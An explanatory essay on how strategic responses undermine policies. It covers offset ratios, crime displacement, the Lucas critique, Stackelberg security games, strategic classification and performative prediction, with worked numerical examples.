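# How opponents' strategic responses undermine policies, and how planners can anticipate them

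## What it means to plan as if nobody will react

Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in the 1970s. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that the detectors also led to more kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. The study used quarterly records of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988.

Planners of many kinds have to deal with other people's reactions. When a firm cuts its prices, its rivals may follow, and when a government taxes one product, buyers may switch to another. Economists, criminologists, energy researchers and military analysts all study such reactions, but mostly under different names (tax avoidance, displacement, rebound, the arms race), so a few common terms make their findings easier to compare. An *intervention* is a policy, rule, technology or investment meant to change some outcome. The *planner*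 is the government, firm or other organisation that chooses it. The *static assumption* is a planner's assumption that other people will behave after the intervention as they did before it. A *strategic response* is a change in behaviour that someone chooses, for their own aims, because of the intervention.

The static assumption is often reasonable. A wheat farmer deciding how much to plant doesn't need to consider how other farmers will respond, because no single farm affects the price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, classical economics could do without a theory of strategic interaction in two unusual settings, perfectly competitive markets and a monopolist facing many small customers. The assumption becomes risky when an intervention matters enough for others to notice it and they have some way to respond.

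### The offset ratio

How much a response matters depends on the gap between two quantities. The *direct effect* is the change in the outcome if everybody else's behaviour stayed fixed. The *total effect* is the change after they have responded. The *offset ratio* puts the two together:

offset ratio = 1 − (total effect ÷ direct effect)

Suppose a police force expects a measure to prevent 100 burglaries a year, assuming that burglars carry on as before. Some burglars move to other streets, and the measure prevents only 40. The burglars' response has removed 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, of the benefit the police expected.

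A ratio of 0 means that the responses left the benefit unchanged, and a ratio of 1 means that they cancelled it. A ratio above 1 means that the intervention backfired. If burglaries rose by 20, for example, the total effect would be −20 and the ratio 1.2. A ratio below 0 means that the responses increased the benefit. A measure that prevented 125 burglaries when the police expected 100 would have a ratio of −0.25.

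According to the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's lecture slides *Strategic Adjustment*, each dollar of US federal student aid lowers what students pay by only 30 cents, a ratio of 0.7. Universities cannot easily expand, so they can cut their own grants and still fill their places. Community colleges and technical schools can add places more easily, so their students do not lose the benefit of the aid in the same way. One intervention can therefore have quite different ratios in different parts of the same market.

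Crime prevention has a better record than the metal detectors might suggest. *Expect offenders to react*, guidance for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that many programmes displace little or no crime, and that displacement seldom cancels the whole benefit. Most ratios therefore lie between 0 and 1, many of them near 0. Some programmes also reduce crime beyond the places or acts they targeted, which pushes the ratio below 0. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*. The Center also describes defiance, in which offenders who regard the policing as illegitimate commit more crimes than before. That could push the ratio above 1, though there is little evidence for it.

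The ratio depends on what the planner measures and when. A planner who counts only hijackings will miss the extra kidnappings and put the offset at zero. In the mid-1990s British police, the Home Office and card issuers made shops seek authorisation for smaller card payments and sent new cards by more secure post. Fraud losses dropped markedly but later began to rise again, mainly through counterfeit cards and purchases made without a card present. An early evaluation would have found a much lower ratio than a late one.

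Even the late figure needs care, though. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes the growth in card-not-present fraud to the rapid expansion of internet sales, which would presumably have attracted thieves whatever card issuers had done in the 1990s. The ratio should include only the part of the later rise that the measures provoked. To isolate that part, the planner has to estimate what would have happened without the measures, because comparing losses before and after is not enough. Some successes also last. Safecracking was once common, but better safes made it very rare, and it has stayed rare.

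### Weather, drivers and opponents

Some plans face no strategic response because nothing on the other side has any aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who must choose between three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% chance of death from cobras. The traveller should take the safe bridge. In a second version, an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and can catch the traveller only by choosing the same bridge. The pursuer would expect the traveller to take the safe bridge, so the one with falling rocks may be a better choice, but the pursuer can work that out too. Any good reason for choosing a bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there. The rocks and cobras are as dangerous as before, but the traveller can no longer choose a bridge by comparing those dangers alone.

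This difference changes how a planner should allocate a budget. Bueno de Mesquita models two sites that share one unit of protection, where a strike on a site with share *x* of the protection succeeds with probability 1 − *x*. If the threat is a storm that hits site A three times out of four and site B otherwise, the best plan is to put all the protection on A, and the damage gets through only a quarter of the time. But if the threat is a terrorist who values the two sites equally and can see where the protection went, that plan is the worst one available, because the terrorist attacks B and succeeds every time. An even split would have reduced the terrorist's chance of success to one half.

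Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved a more general version of the problem. A planner facing chance events should concentrate resources on the priority sites where they have the greatest impact. A planner facing what they call "an adverse interested party" should spread resources to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution divides the budget proportionally, as is common practice.

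Unlike terrorists, many people who react to a policy are not trying to defeat it. A driver who buys a more efficient car pays less for each kilometre and may therefore drive further, which loses some of the fuel saving even if the driver supports the energy policy. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, part I* (Heun and colleagues, 2025) uses "backfire" for the case in which the response outweighs the saving. An adapting population can therefore do as much damage to a plan as a hostile one, but its response is usually easier to forecast. Drivers do not hide their mileage to mislead the energy ministry, and their past reactions to fuel prices are some guide to their future ones, at least until a new policy changes the conditions behind those reactions, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in his critique of policy forecasting.

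Opponents gain when the planner fails, so they have a reason to look for the weakest point in a plan and to conceal how they intend to exploit it. In the extreme case, a *zero-sum game*, one side can gain only at the other's expense. Few real conflicts are purely zero-sum. For example, a burglar and a police officer would both rather avoid a shoot-out.

Carmakers evidently adjusted their cars to reduce the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a charge on cars with poor fuel economy. The tax falls in steps as fuel economy rises, and in most years each step came at a rating ending in .5 miles per gallon. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod, whose 2012 figures Bueno de Mesquita reproduces, counted 150 models with ratings ending in .5 and 99 with ratings ending in .4, just below a step. In a related fuel-economy rating that had no such steps, the decimals were spread roughly evenly.

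Whether that makes them opponents depends on what the tax was for. If the government wanted revenue, they were opponents, because every dollar a manufacturer saved was a dollar the government lost. If it wanted cars to burn less fuel, the manufacturers did what it wanted, although in some cases only by a tenth of a mile per gallon. American parents are an even milder case. A child born in December brings a tax benefit a year earlier than one born in January. Among children born within a week of the new year, a $500 increase in that benefit raises the chance of a December birth by more than 25%. These parents cost the treasury money, but it would be odd to call them its adversaries. An opponent is best understood as someone whose aims conflict with the planner's on a particular outcome, and the same person can be an ally on another.

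### Best responses and who moves first

The remaining terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. A *best response* is the action that serves an actor best, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of actions in which each actor's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by being the only one to change their action. In a *leader–follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits to an action first, and the other sees this and responds. Many interventions have this form, since a government usually has to publish a law before enforcing it.

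*Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, by An and Tambe, gives a small example of how the terms relate. The leader chooses a or b, and the follower chooses c or d. Each cell of the payoff table lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

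If the leader plays a, the follower's best response is c, which gives the follower 1 instead of 0. If the leader plays b, the best response is d. When both sides choose at the same time, the leader should play a, because it gives the leader more than b whichever move the follower makes. The follower therefore plays c, and the leader gets 3.

Now suppose that the leader has been playing b and the follower has been answering with d, which gives the leader 4. A leader who makes the static assumption expects the follower to keep playing d, sees in the d column that a would give 5, and switches to a. The direct effect of the switch is a gain of 1. But the follower's best response to a is c, so the leader's payoff drops to 3, and the total effect is a loss of 1. The offset ratio is 1 − (−1/1), or 2.

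A leader who anticipates the follower's reply will commit to b and get a payoff of 4. The leader can do better still by committing to choose between a and b at random, with equal chances. The follower still prefers d, because it gives the follower an average payoff of 1 while c gives 0.5, and the leader averages 4.5.

Real planners rarely know the other side's payoffs this precisely, and real followers don't always choose the best reply. An and Tambe assume that terrorists study a target closely before they attack, that poachers observe and plan less thoroughly, and that opportunistic thieves do so even less. More effort by one side may also make the other want to do either less (the actions are *strategic substitutes*) or more (*strategic complements*).

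### Four kinds of response

In *substitution*, people switch to another target, method, place or time, as when kidnappings replace hijackings. In *evasion*, they continue the targeted behaviour but hide it or alter what the planner measures, as New York City schools did when they manipulated exam scores to get pupils over the pass mark. In *rebound*, people use part of a gain in efficiency, safety or income to do more of the activity, or a counterparty captures the gain, as universities captured much of the student aid. In *escalation*, the other side raises its effort or retaliates, which prompts further responses.

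### Merton on unanticipated consequences

The sociologist Robert K. Merton asked in 1936 why deliberate action so often has results that nobody foresaw. Sociologists almost unanimously credit his essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, with starting their debate on the subject, according to *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015). Merton distinguished unanticipated consequences from undesirable ones, since a surprise can be welcome. His topic is also wider than strategic response, because it includes unforeseen physical effects, such as irrigation slowly salting the soil, that do not depend on anyone's reaction.

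Merton gave five causes of unanticipated consequences. People act in ignorance, because the relevant knowledge does not exist or would take too long to gather. They make errors, often by repeating out of habit what worked before without checking whether circumstances have changed. They may want the immediate result so much that they do not look beyond it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may hold a basic value that requires the action regardless of its consequences. And a prediction, once public, can change the behaviour it was about.

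Only this last cause is directly about other people's responses. Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. But Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer helped to spread the labour organisation that slowed this process. Error from habit is close to the static assumption, because what has changed may be that others have learned from the planner's earlier moves. Ignorance is also relevant when an opponent works to keep the planner ignorant. The other two causes concern the planner's state of mind, so they may explain why nobody looked for a response, but not why opponents responded.

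Merton's list has no separate entry for an adversary who foresees a plan and prepares for it. He wrote it eight years before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first general mathematical treatment of game theory. But his point about predictions also applies to policies, because announcing a policy tells people what is coming. In May 2004 the Australian government announced a $3,000 payment for every child born on or after 1 July. According to the count Bueno de Mesquita cites, families and their doctors delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify, over 200 of them by a week or more.

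## Why past behaviour can mislead once a policy changes

Thieves stay away from Fort Knox, the US government's gold depository in Kentucky, because it is heavily guarded. Nobody has ever robbed it, so an analyst who looked only at that record would find no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and might wrongly advise the government to save money by removing the guards. The record shows only how thieves behave when the gold is heavily guarded, so the analyst cannot use it to predict what they would do if the guards were removed.

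Many planners measure how people behaved under the old policy and use those measurements to forecast what a new one will do. This is a mistake because people may change their behaviour in response to the new policy.

### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s, economists who advised governments relied on large statistical models of the national economy. They used post-war data to estimate how much households spend out of their income, how much firms invest, and so on. To compare policies, they fed different taxes or interest rates into the model and kept the estimated relationships the same. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such simulations offer "no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies".

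His argument has two premises. One is that the relationships in these models summarise people's decisions, and that people decide partly by looking ahead, so what they do depends on the policy they expect. The other is that a new policy changes what they expect, and so changes how they decide. It follows that relationships estimated under the old policy need not hold under the new one. Lucas wrote this as an equation for the state of the economy in the next period:

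y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t) )

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is the current policy setting, such as this year's tax rate, and *ε* is a random shock. The term *λ* describes the rule by which the government chooses *x*, and *θ* describes how people respond, for instance the share of extra income they spend. A change in the rule affects *y* directly through *x* and also through *θ*. A planner who makes the static assumption changes *x* but keeps the old *θ*.

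Lucas's best example is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming every credit was permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession intends it to be temporary. Firms know this, so they have a reason to buy equipment before the credit ends.

If a $100 machine loses 15% of its value each year and a firm's capital costs 14% a year (the rates Lucas used), owning the machine for a year costs the firm $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines to $90 now and in every later year, which cuts the annual cost to $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm still pays $90, but its used machine will be worth $85 next year because other buyers will then have to pay full price for new ones. The cost for the year falls to $17.60, a saving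 of $11.40.

The prospect of a credit also makes firms hold back when there isn't one. If there is a one-in-five chance that a year without a credit will be followed by a year with one, a firm that buys at full price risks seeing its machine lose value. This risk adds $1.70 to its expected cost. When the credit arrives, the cost of owning a machine therefore drops by $13.10 in all, about 4.5 times the $2.90 that the standard method assumes. In Lucas's model, investment responds in the same proportion. He warned that the multiple depends on how fast firms can adjust, but still expected the true effect to be several times the usual estimate. If the usual estimate counts as the direct effect, the offset ratio is about −3.5. Planners who ignored the response would have greatly underestimated the policy's effect.

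With inflation, the error ran the other way. Unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, and the big models implied that a government could keep it low by accepting higher inflation permanently. In Lucas's account, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the price of its own product. If inflation has averaged 2% and jumps to 4%, output rises. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, firms come to expect it and output returns to its normal path, so the offset ratio is 1. Lucas observed that the models had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his day, but not the later worsening of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

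### How far the premises hold

The first premise is weaker for people who don't look ahead, and economists disagree about how much people do. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, reviewed estimates of how much expected inflation influences current inflation in the United States. On a scale where 0 means that only past inflation matters, he put the plausible range at 0 to 0.6. At 0, that part of the critique doesn't apply in his model. But some responses don't require a forecast, as when a thief sees that the guards have gone.

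The second premise holds only if people notice the new policy and understand it, as Lucas accepted. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people will work out the new policy only gradually, and no economist can predict how their behaviour will change in the meantime. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This advice suits a finance ministry better than a police force, which has reason to keep its patrol plans from burglars.

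The economist Christopher Sims raised a different objection in the 1980s. He doubted that people treat any policy rule as permanent. They may instead assign probabilities to several possible rules. They would then already have allowed for an apparent change of rule, and would have less reason to change how they make decisions.

Even if both premises hold, they don't establish how large the change will be. Rudebusch pointed out that an old relationship can look stable because the policy has changed very little or because people's behaviour depends only weakly on it. Neither possibility refutes Lucas, who made rough calculations of the change's size himself, but both affect whether a planner needs to worry.

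### Looking for the shift in real data

Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, used statistical studies to argue that his critique had little relevance to their actual work, according to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues. Many later studies seemed to support them. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also tested an equation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom for *super exogeneity*, which means that the equation stays the same when the process behind its inputs changes. The result was evidence against the critique, as it had been in numerous other studies.

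American monetary policy had clearly changed. By one set of estimates that Rudebusch used, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. It was therefore puzzling that simple models fitted to past data, with no explicit role for expectations, often appeared stable across the change.

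Rudebusch simulated economies in which Lucas was right by construction, because people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. The bank followed an early-style rule for 120 quarters and a later-style rule for the next 120. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied a Chow test, which compares the equations for the two periods. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. In the median case the test detected a shift in only 6% of samples, barely above the 5% expected if nothing had changed. The coefficients themselves had hardly moved, so the low detection rate was not simply due to a weak test. The main exception came when he made the economy more sensitive to interest rates.

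Other economists blamed the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, ran a similar exercise with a different model and concluded that the super exogeneity test cannot detect the problem in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that the standard Chow test can fail because it requires random errors of the same size in both periods, and a tougher policy on inflation can make the errors smaller. In their simulations, the uncorrected test detected a shift in the output and inflation equations no more than 10% of the time, and correcting for the change in errors raised the detection rate about fivefold. When they applied the correction to American data, they found the instability that Lucas had predicted.

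Much of this disagreement arises from different assumptions about how drastically the Federal Reserve changed policy around 1980. Lubik and Surico assumed an early rule that raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation, which was so weak that the economy had no unique equilibrium. Rudebusch had strengthened his early rules to avoid unstable results. When Lubik and Surico instead simulated a move between two firm rules, their correction made much less difference. The studies are therefore more compatible than they look. A moderate policy change may barely affect behaviour, while a move to a different kind of regime can alter it substantially.

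### When a static estimate is good enough

Leeper and Zha (2003) looked for the range of interventions that American monetary policymakers could make without significantly changing people's beliefs about the policy regime. Within that range, a forecast from past relationships can be reliable.

The same reasoning applies outside central banking. A static estimate is probably good enough if the new policy lies within the range of what people have already experienced, if they are unlikely to notice it, if they have few ways to respond, or if their response would hardly affect the outcome. Removing the guards from Fort Knox meets none of these conditions.

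Forecasting only a short way ahead gives less protection than it seems to. Lucas agreed that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the equations to fit recent errors. He also expected most people to adapt slowly. But some policies change behaviour at once. If a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, households know their incomes will recover, so they immediately spend a larger share of what they have left. A forecast based on the old share will be wrong from the first quarter.

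When a static estimate isn't enough, many economists try to model people's underlying tastes and the technology available to them, because they think policy is less likely to change these. But Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) noted that economists had put relatively little effort into testing how much the Lucas critique mattered in practice, and asked whether anyone could find a model that stays the same across policies. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that for a broad family of simplified economic models, researchers can instead work out what a different policy rule would do from the measured effects of past policy surprises and of news about future policy. This approach is robust to the Lucas critique because the effects of news already include people's reactions to what they expect. However, it requires good measurements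 of both kinds of effects, and real economies may not behave like the simplified models.

### Predictions that change their own data

Computer scientists met the same problem when companies began using machine learning to make decisions about people. A bank might train a model on past borrowers and use it to decide which new applicants to approve. The model's accuracy on old data may not hold for new applicants, because those who learn what the bank rewards can change the information it sees.

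Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in 2016, under the name *strategic classification*. An institution commits to a decision rule, and people then spend money or effort changing their own features to get a better decision. In this leader–follower game, the institution should choose its rule with those changes in mind. Some changes are pure gaming, like the carmakers' extra tenth of a mile per gallon, but others are real improvements. A borrower who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan may have become a safer customer.

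In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues generalised the idea as *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data that will later be used to judge it. The data can change even if nobody is trying to get a better decision from the model. Retraining on new data may not solve the problem, because each new model changes the data again and the process may never settle down.

Suppose an app forecasts how long a drive will take, and some drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so that the average drive takes 60 minutes minus half the forecast. If the app starts by forecasting 30 minutes, the drive takes 45. The retrained app forecasts 45, and the drive takes 37.5. The next rounds give 41.25 and then 39.4, and the forecasts approach 40, the only forecast that comes true. Now suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that the drive takes 100 minutes minus one and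 a half times the forecast. A forecast of 40 would still come true, but an app that starts at 30 moves to 55, then 17.5, then 73.75, getting further from 40 with each round of retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle on a single model:

ε < γ / β

The first quantity, *ε*, is the sensitivity of the data, the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The other two describe the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *γ* is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point, and *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. In the driving example, with squared error as the loss, *γ*/*β* is 1, and the sensitivity is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which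 is one half in the first case.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Retraining finds a model that does well on the data it has produced, but a different model might have produced better data. In *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, Handina and Mazumdar (2024) also found that a more flexible model can do worse than a simpler one, even with enough data, when the designer and the people responding adapt to each other. If the designer commits first and others respond, the flexible model does at least as well given enough data, as designers usually expect. In the previous section's payoff table, for instance, a leader who moves at the same time as the follower would do better without the option to play a.

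Retraining also requires the planner to deploy a model, see what happens and try again, which may be impractical. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, therefore looked for guarantees available before deployment. In their example, an insurer sets premiums using a car's safety features and colour, both of which correlate with claims. Drivers can lower their premiums by adding safety features, which also reduces the real risk, or by picking a different colour, which doesn't.

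If an insurer predicts claims only from their causes, drivers gain nothing by changing their car's colour. They can still change the causes, but the link between those causes and claims stays the same. Kühne and colleagues proved that the insurer can often do at least as well with a somewhat larger set of variables, which can include consequences of the outcome that people can't manipulate. The proof applies to two common kinds of aim that people might have when they respond. The insurer needs to know which variables people can change, but not exactly how they will react. Economists tried something similar after Lucas, when they looked for relationships that a new policy wouldn't change.

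### Judging a new policy from old records

Planners often want to know how well a new policy would work but have records only from the old one. Statisticians call estimating the new policy's performance from those records *off-policy evaluation*. The usual methods reweight the old cases to resemble those the new policy would produce, and they assume that people's features do not depend on the policy. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*.

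A bank may want to use its records to estimate the profit from a new lending rule. If it has published its current rule, those records show applicants only after they have adjusted to it. Two applicants may look identical on paper, although one has always had low debts and the other has only just managed, with difficulty, to pay debts off. A different rule would affect the two differently, but the bank's records don't show which is which.

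Vo and colleagues propose that the bank keep its rule private at first, so that people apply as they are. The bank then suggests at least two changes to each rejected applicant and gives the chance of approval that each would bring. The applicant can make one and reapply. This gives the bank a record of the applicant before and after the change, and it learns something about how much the applicant minds the effort.

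Suppose a rejected applicant has a 20% chance of approval without any changes. One suggestion would raise the chance to 50% for one unit of effort, and another would raise it to 70% for three units. An applicant who takes the first suggestion must value a unit of effort at less than 30 percentage points of approval, or they would have changed nothing. They must also value it at more than 10 points, or they would have taken the second suggestion. From many such choices, the bank can estimate how the value placed on effort varies among applicants. It can then predict who would change what under the new rule, and adjust its old profit records to match.

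The method depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that applicants consider only the changes the bank suggests and choose the best of these for themselves, but someone determined to deceive the bank is unlikely to keep to its list. It also assumes that the bank knows how much effort each change takes relative to the others, and that how hard applicants find it to make an effort follows a log-normal distribution.

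In tests, the estimated value of the new policy approached the true value as the number of applicants grew, while estimates based on the wrong effort costs stayed wrong. One set of tests used a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, which Vo and colleagues expanded with 200,000 artificial records. But they simulated the applicants' responses using the same model of behaviour that the method assumes. The tests therefore show that the method works if people behave that way, but not whether real borrowers do. In a separate test, Vo and colleagues added 1,000 applicants who sometimes made random changes instead of following the suggestions. The resulting error shrank as the sample grew, but the number of these applicants stayed fixed, so their share of the total fell. A bank with a constant share of unpredictable customers could not count on the same improvement.

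## Working out an opponent's best reply

When old records are a poor guide to a new policy, a planner can sometimes predict the other side's response from what it wants. Economists first did this for competing firms. In the nineteenth century Antoine Cournot analysed two firms that choose their output at the same time. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg instead had one firm move first and the other react. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) gives the example of General Motors, which led the early American car industry while Ford and Chrysler followed.

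A leader in such a game works backwards. It finds the follower's best response to each move it could make, then picks the move that leads to the best outcome for itself. Economists call this *backward induction*. The leader has to know what the follower wants, but the follower only has to see what the leader has done, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*.

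### Guarding two targets

The terrorist in Bueno de Mesquita's two-site model valued both sites equally. Suppose instead that the attacker values target A at 3 and target B at 1, and that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. As before, the attacker sees how the defender has divided one unit of protection and then strikes one target. The chance of success is 1 minus that target's share of the protection.

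Without protection, the attacker strikes A and the defender loses 3. A defender who expects the attacker to keep striking A will put all the protection there, hoping to lose nothing. But B is unprotected, so the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 1. The direct effect of the protection is 3 and the total effect is 2, so the offset ratio is one third.

To do better, the defender needs the attacker's best response to every possible division. If A gets share *a*, B gets 1 − *a*, and the attacker can expect:

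attack on A: 3(1 − a)

attack on B: 1 − (1 − a) = a

| Share on A | Value of attacking A | Value of attacking B | Best response | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | A | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | either | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | B | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |

The attacker prefers A as long as 3(1 − *a*) is greater than *a*, or *a* is below 0.75. Up to that point, extra protection for A reduces the defender's loss. Beyond it, the attacker switches to B, and taking more protection from B increases the loss. The best division is therefore 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, with a loss of 0.75.

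At that division, the attacker gains nothing by moving to B, so the offset ratio is 0 and the total effect equals the direct effect, 2.25. Putting everything on A has a direct effect of 3 but a total effect of 2. A planner who compared only direct effects would have rejected the division, even though its total effect is larger.

For any two values, A's share should be A's value to the attacker divided by the sum of both values. The answer changes if the attacker loses something by failing, as in Iqbal and colleagues' model of drones attacking tanks. If the attacker lost 1 and the defender gained 1 whenever an attack on either target failed, the best division would be two thirds and one third.

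With more targets, the lecture slides *Strategic Adjustment* give a procedure. The defender spends on the target the attacker values most until it is only as attractive as the next one, then spends on both until they are only as attractive as the third, and so on until the money runs out. In a classroom exercise from the slides, the defender has 100 units to spread over four targets that the attacker values at 16, 12, 8 and 4. The first 25 units go to the top target, which lowers its expected value to 12. About 58 more lower the top two to 8. The defender spreads the remaining 17 over the top three, so the four targets end with about 54, 38, 8 and 0 units. The attacker still has no reason to choose the undefended target, because attacking it is worth 4 and attacking any of the others is worth about 7.4.

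In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) worked out the defender's best allocation in a general framework of this kind, starting from a baseline in which protecting one site does not make the others any safer. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), he showed that in the sequential game the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even when the two sides value the sites differently.

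In Powell's model, the defender can also spend on border security, intelligence or operations against the terrorists, which protect every site if they succeed, so the attacker can't avoid them by choosing another target. If intelligence work stopped one in five attacks on either target, the loss in the two-target example would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. *Strategic Adjustment* recommends broad measures for this reason, such as intelligence rather than airport security, or a carbon tax rather than fuel-economy standards for cars.

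Some protection against attackers also works against threats that don't respond to it. For instance, preparations for a bioterror attack may help in a natural epidemic. Many emergency planners take an "all-hazards" approach, looking for measures that work against every kind of disaster, but Zhuang and Bier (2007) object that it does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

To see how the two kinds of threat combine, suppose the protection in the example consists of stronger walls, which also keep out floods. Starting from the 0.75/0.25 division, moving protection from B to A raises the loss from attacks by 1 per unit moved, so it is worthwhile only if the expected flood loss at an unprotected A is more than 1. If floods threaten B instead, moving protection there is worthwhile only if the expected flood loss at an unprotected B is more than 3. The division therefore stays the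 same unless the flood risk exceeds the threshold, in which case all the protection goes to the flooded site.

### Should the defender's own priorities count?

*Strategic Adjustment* concludes from the two-target model that the best policy depends on how much the terrorists care about each target, but not on how much the government does. In this model, giving extra protection to the targets the government values most is a mistake.

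The logic is sound within the model. Suppose the attacker still values A and B at 3 and 1, but the defender's loss would be 10 if A were lost and 1 if B were lost. Giving A a share of 0.76 is enough to send the attacker to B, where the defender's expected loss is 0.76. A share of 0.9 would also send the attacker to B, but the expected loss would rise to 0.9. Once the attacker prefers B, guarding A more heavily only makes B easier to hit.

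At exactly 0.75, however, the attacker is indifferent between the two sites. The defender would lose 0.75 on average from an attack on B and 2.5 from an attack on A, so how the attacker breaks the tie matters a good deal. In the equilibrium that Powell describes, the attacker picks whichever of the equally attractive sites hurts the defender least. The defender can bring this about by moving a very small amount of protection from B to A. The defender's own priorities therefore determine which site to steer the attacker towards, but they barely affect how protection is divided.

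The nudge is small only if protection can be divided finely. Suppose a defender has four guards, each providing a quarter of a unit of protection. The defender can leave the attacker indifferent, with a possible loss of 2.5, or put all four guards on A, with a certain loss of 1. A cautious defender would put all four on A. If the defender instead valued B at 10 and A at 1, the same caution would favour two guards on each. So when guards can't be divided, the defender's priorities can change the plan completely.

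They also matter when the attacker can strike several targets. If the attacker can hit both A and B, protecting one doesn't divert the attack to the other, because the attacker will hit both anyway. The defender should then guard the target it values most. In the original example, where the defender's losses are 3 for A and 1 for B, putting all the protection on A now leads to a loss of 1, while the 0.75/0.25 split leads to a loss of 1.5.

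A defender may not need a different plan for an attacker who can't see the defences. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if there is a single attack and each guard can go to any one target, the best allocation against an attacker who observes it is also an equilibrium allocation when the attacker observes nothing. In that second case, the defender's values affect only the attacker's behaviour. If losing A is ten times as bad for the defender as losing B, the attacker will strike A one time in eleven and B the rest of the time. The defender keeps guarding A because attacks on it, though rare, would do so much more harm.

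This assumes that the attacker has worked out what the defender is likely to do. If the attacker instead picks a target by tossing a coin, the attack is like a storm in that it doesn't respond to the defences, and the defender should allocate protection according to its own losses. Its expected loss would then be 0.5 if it put everything on A and about 1.6 if it used the 0.75/0.25 division. The claim in the slides is therefore best read as advice for a defender who faces one well-informed or shrewd attacker and can adjust its protection finely.

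### Rivals that retreat and rivals that hit back

The attacker and defender in the two-target game want opposite things, so the attacker's reply can only hurt the defender. In business, a rival's reply can also help the firm it responds to.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 3 per unit. Firm 1 is considering machinery that would cut its unit cost to 0. The rival will see the machinery, and then both firms will choose how much to produce. The price depends on their combined output:

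price = 15 − q1 − q2

Firm 1 has to work out the market outcome with and without the machinery before deciding whether to buy it. If its unit cost is *c*, its most profitable output is (15 − *c* − q2)/2. The rival's is (12 − q1)/2. Without the machinery, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 7 and each earns 16.

With the machinery, Firm 1 would raise its output to 5.5 and earn 30.25 if the rival went on producing 4. But the rival's best response to a larger Firm 1 is to produce less, so it cuts back to 3, and Firm 1 expands to 6 and earns 36. The direct effect is 14.25 and the total effect is 20. The offset ratio is about −0.40, which is negative because the rival's response increased the benefit.

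Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. Firm 1's sales are:

q1 = 12 − 2p1 + p2

The rival's sales follow the same formula with the prices exchanged. Firm 1's best price is (12 + 2*c* + p2)/4 and the rival's is (18 + p1)/4. Without the machinery, each firm charges 6 and earns 18. With it, Firm 1 would charge 4.5 and earn 40.5 if the rival stayed at 6. But the rival responds by cutting its price to 5.6, and Firm 1 ends up charging 4.4 and earning 38.72. The direct effect on Firm 1's profit is 22.5, the total effect is 20.72, and the offset ratio is about 0.08.

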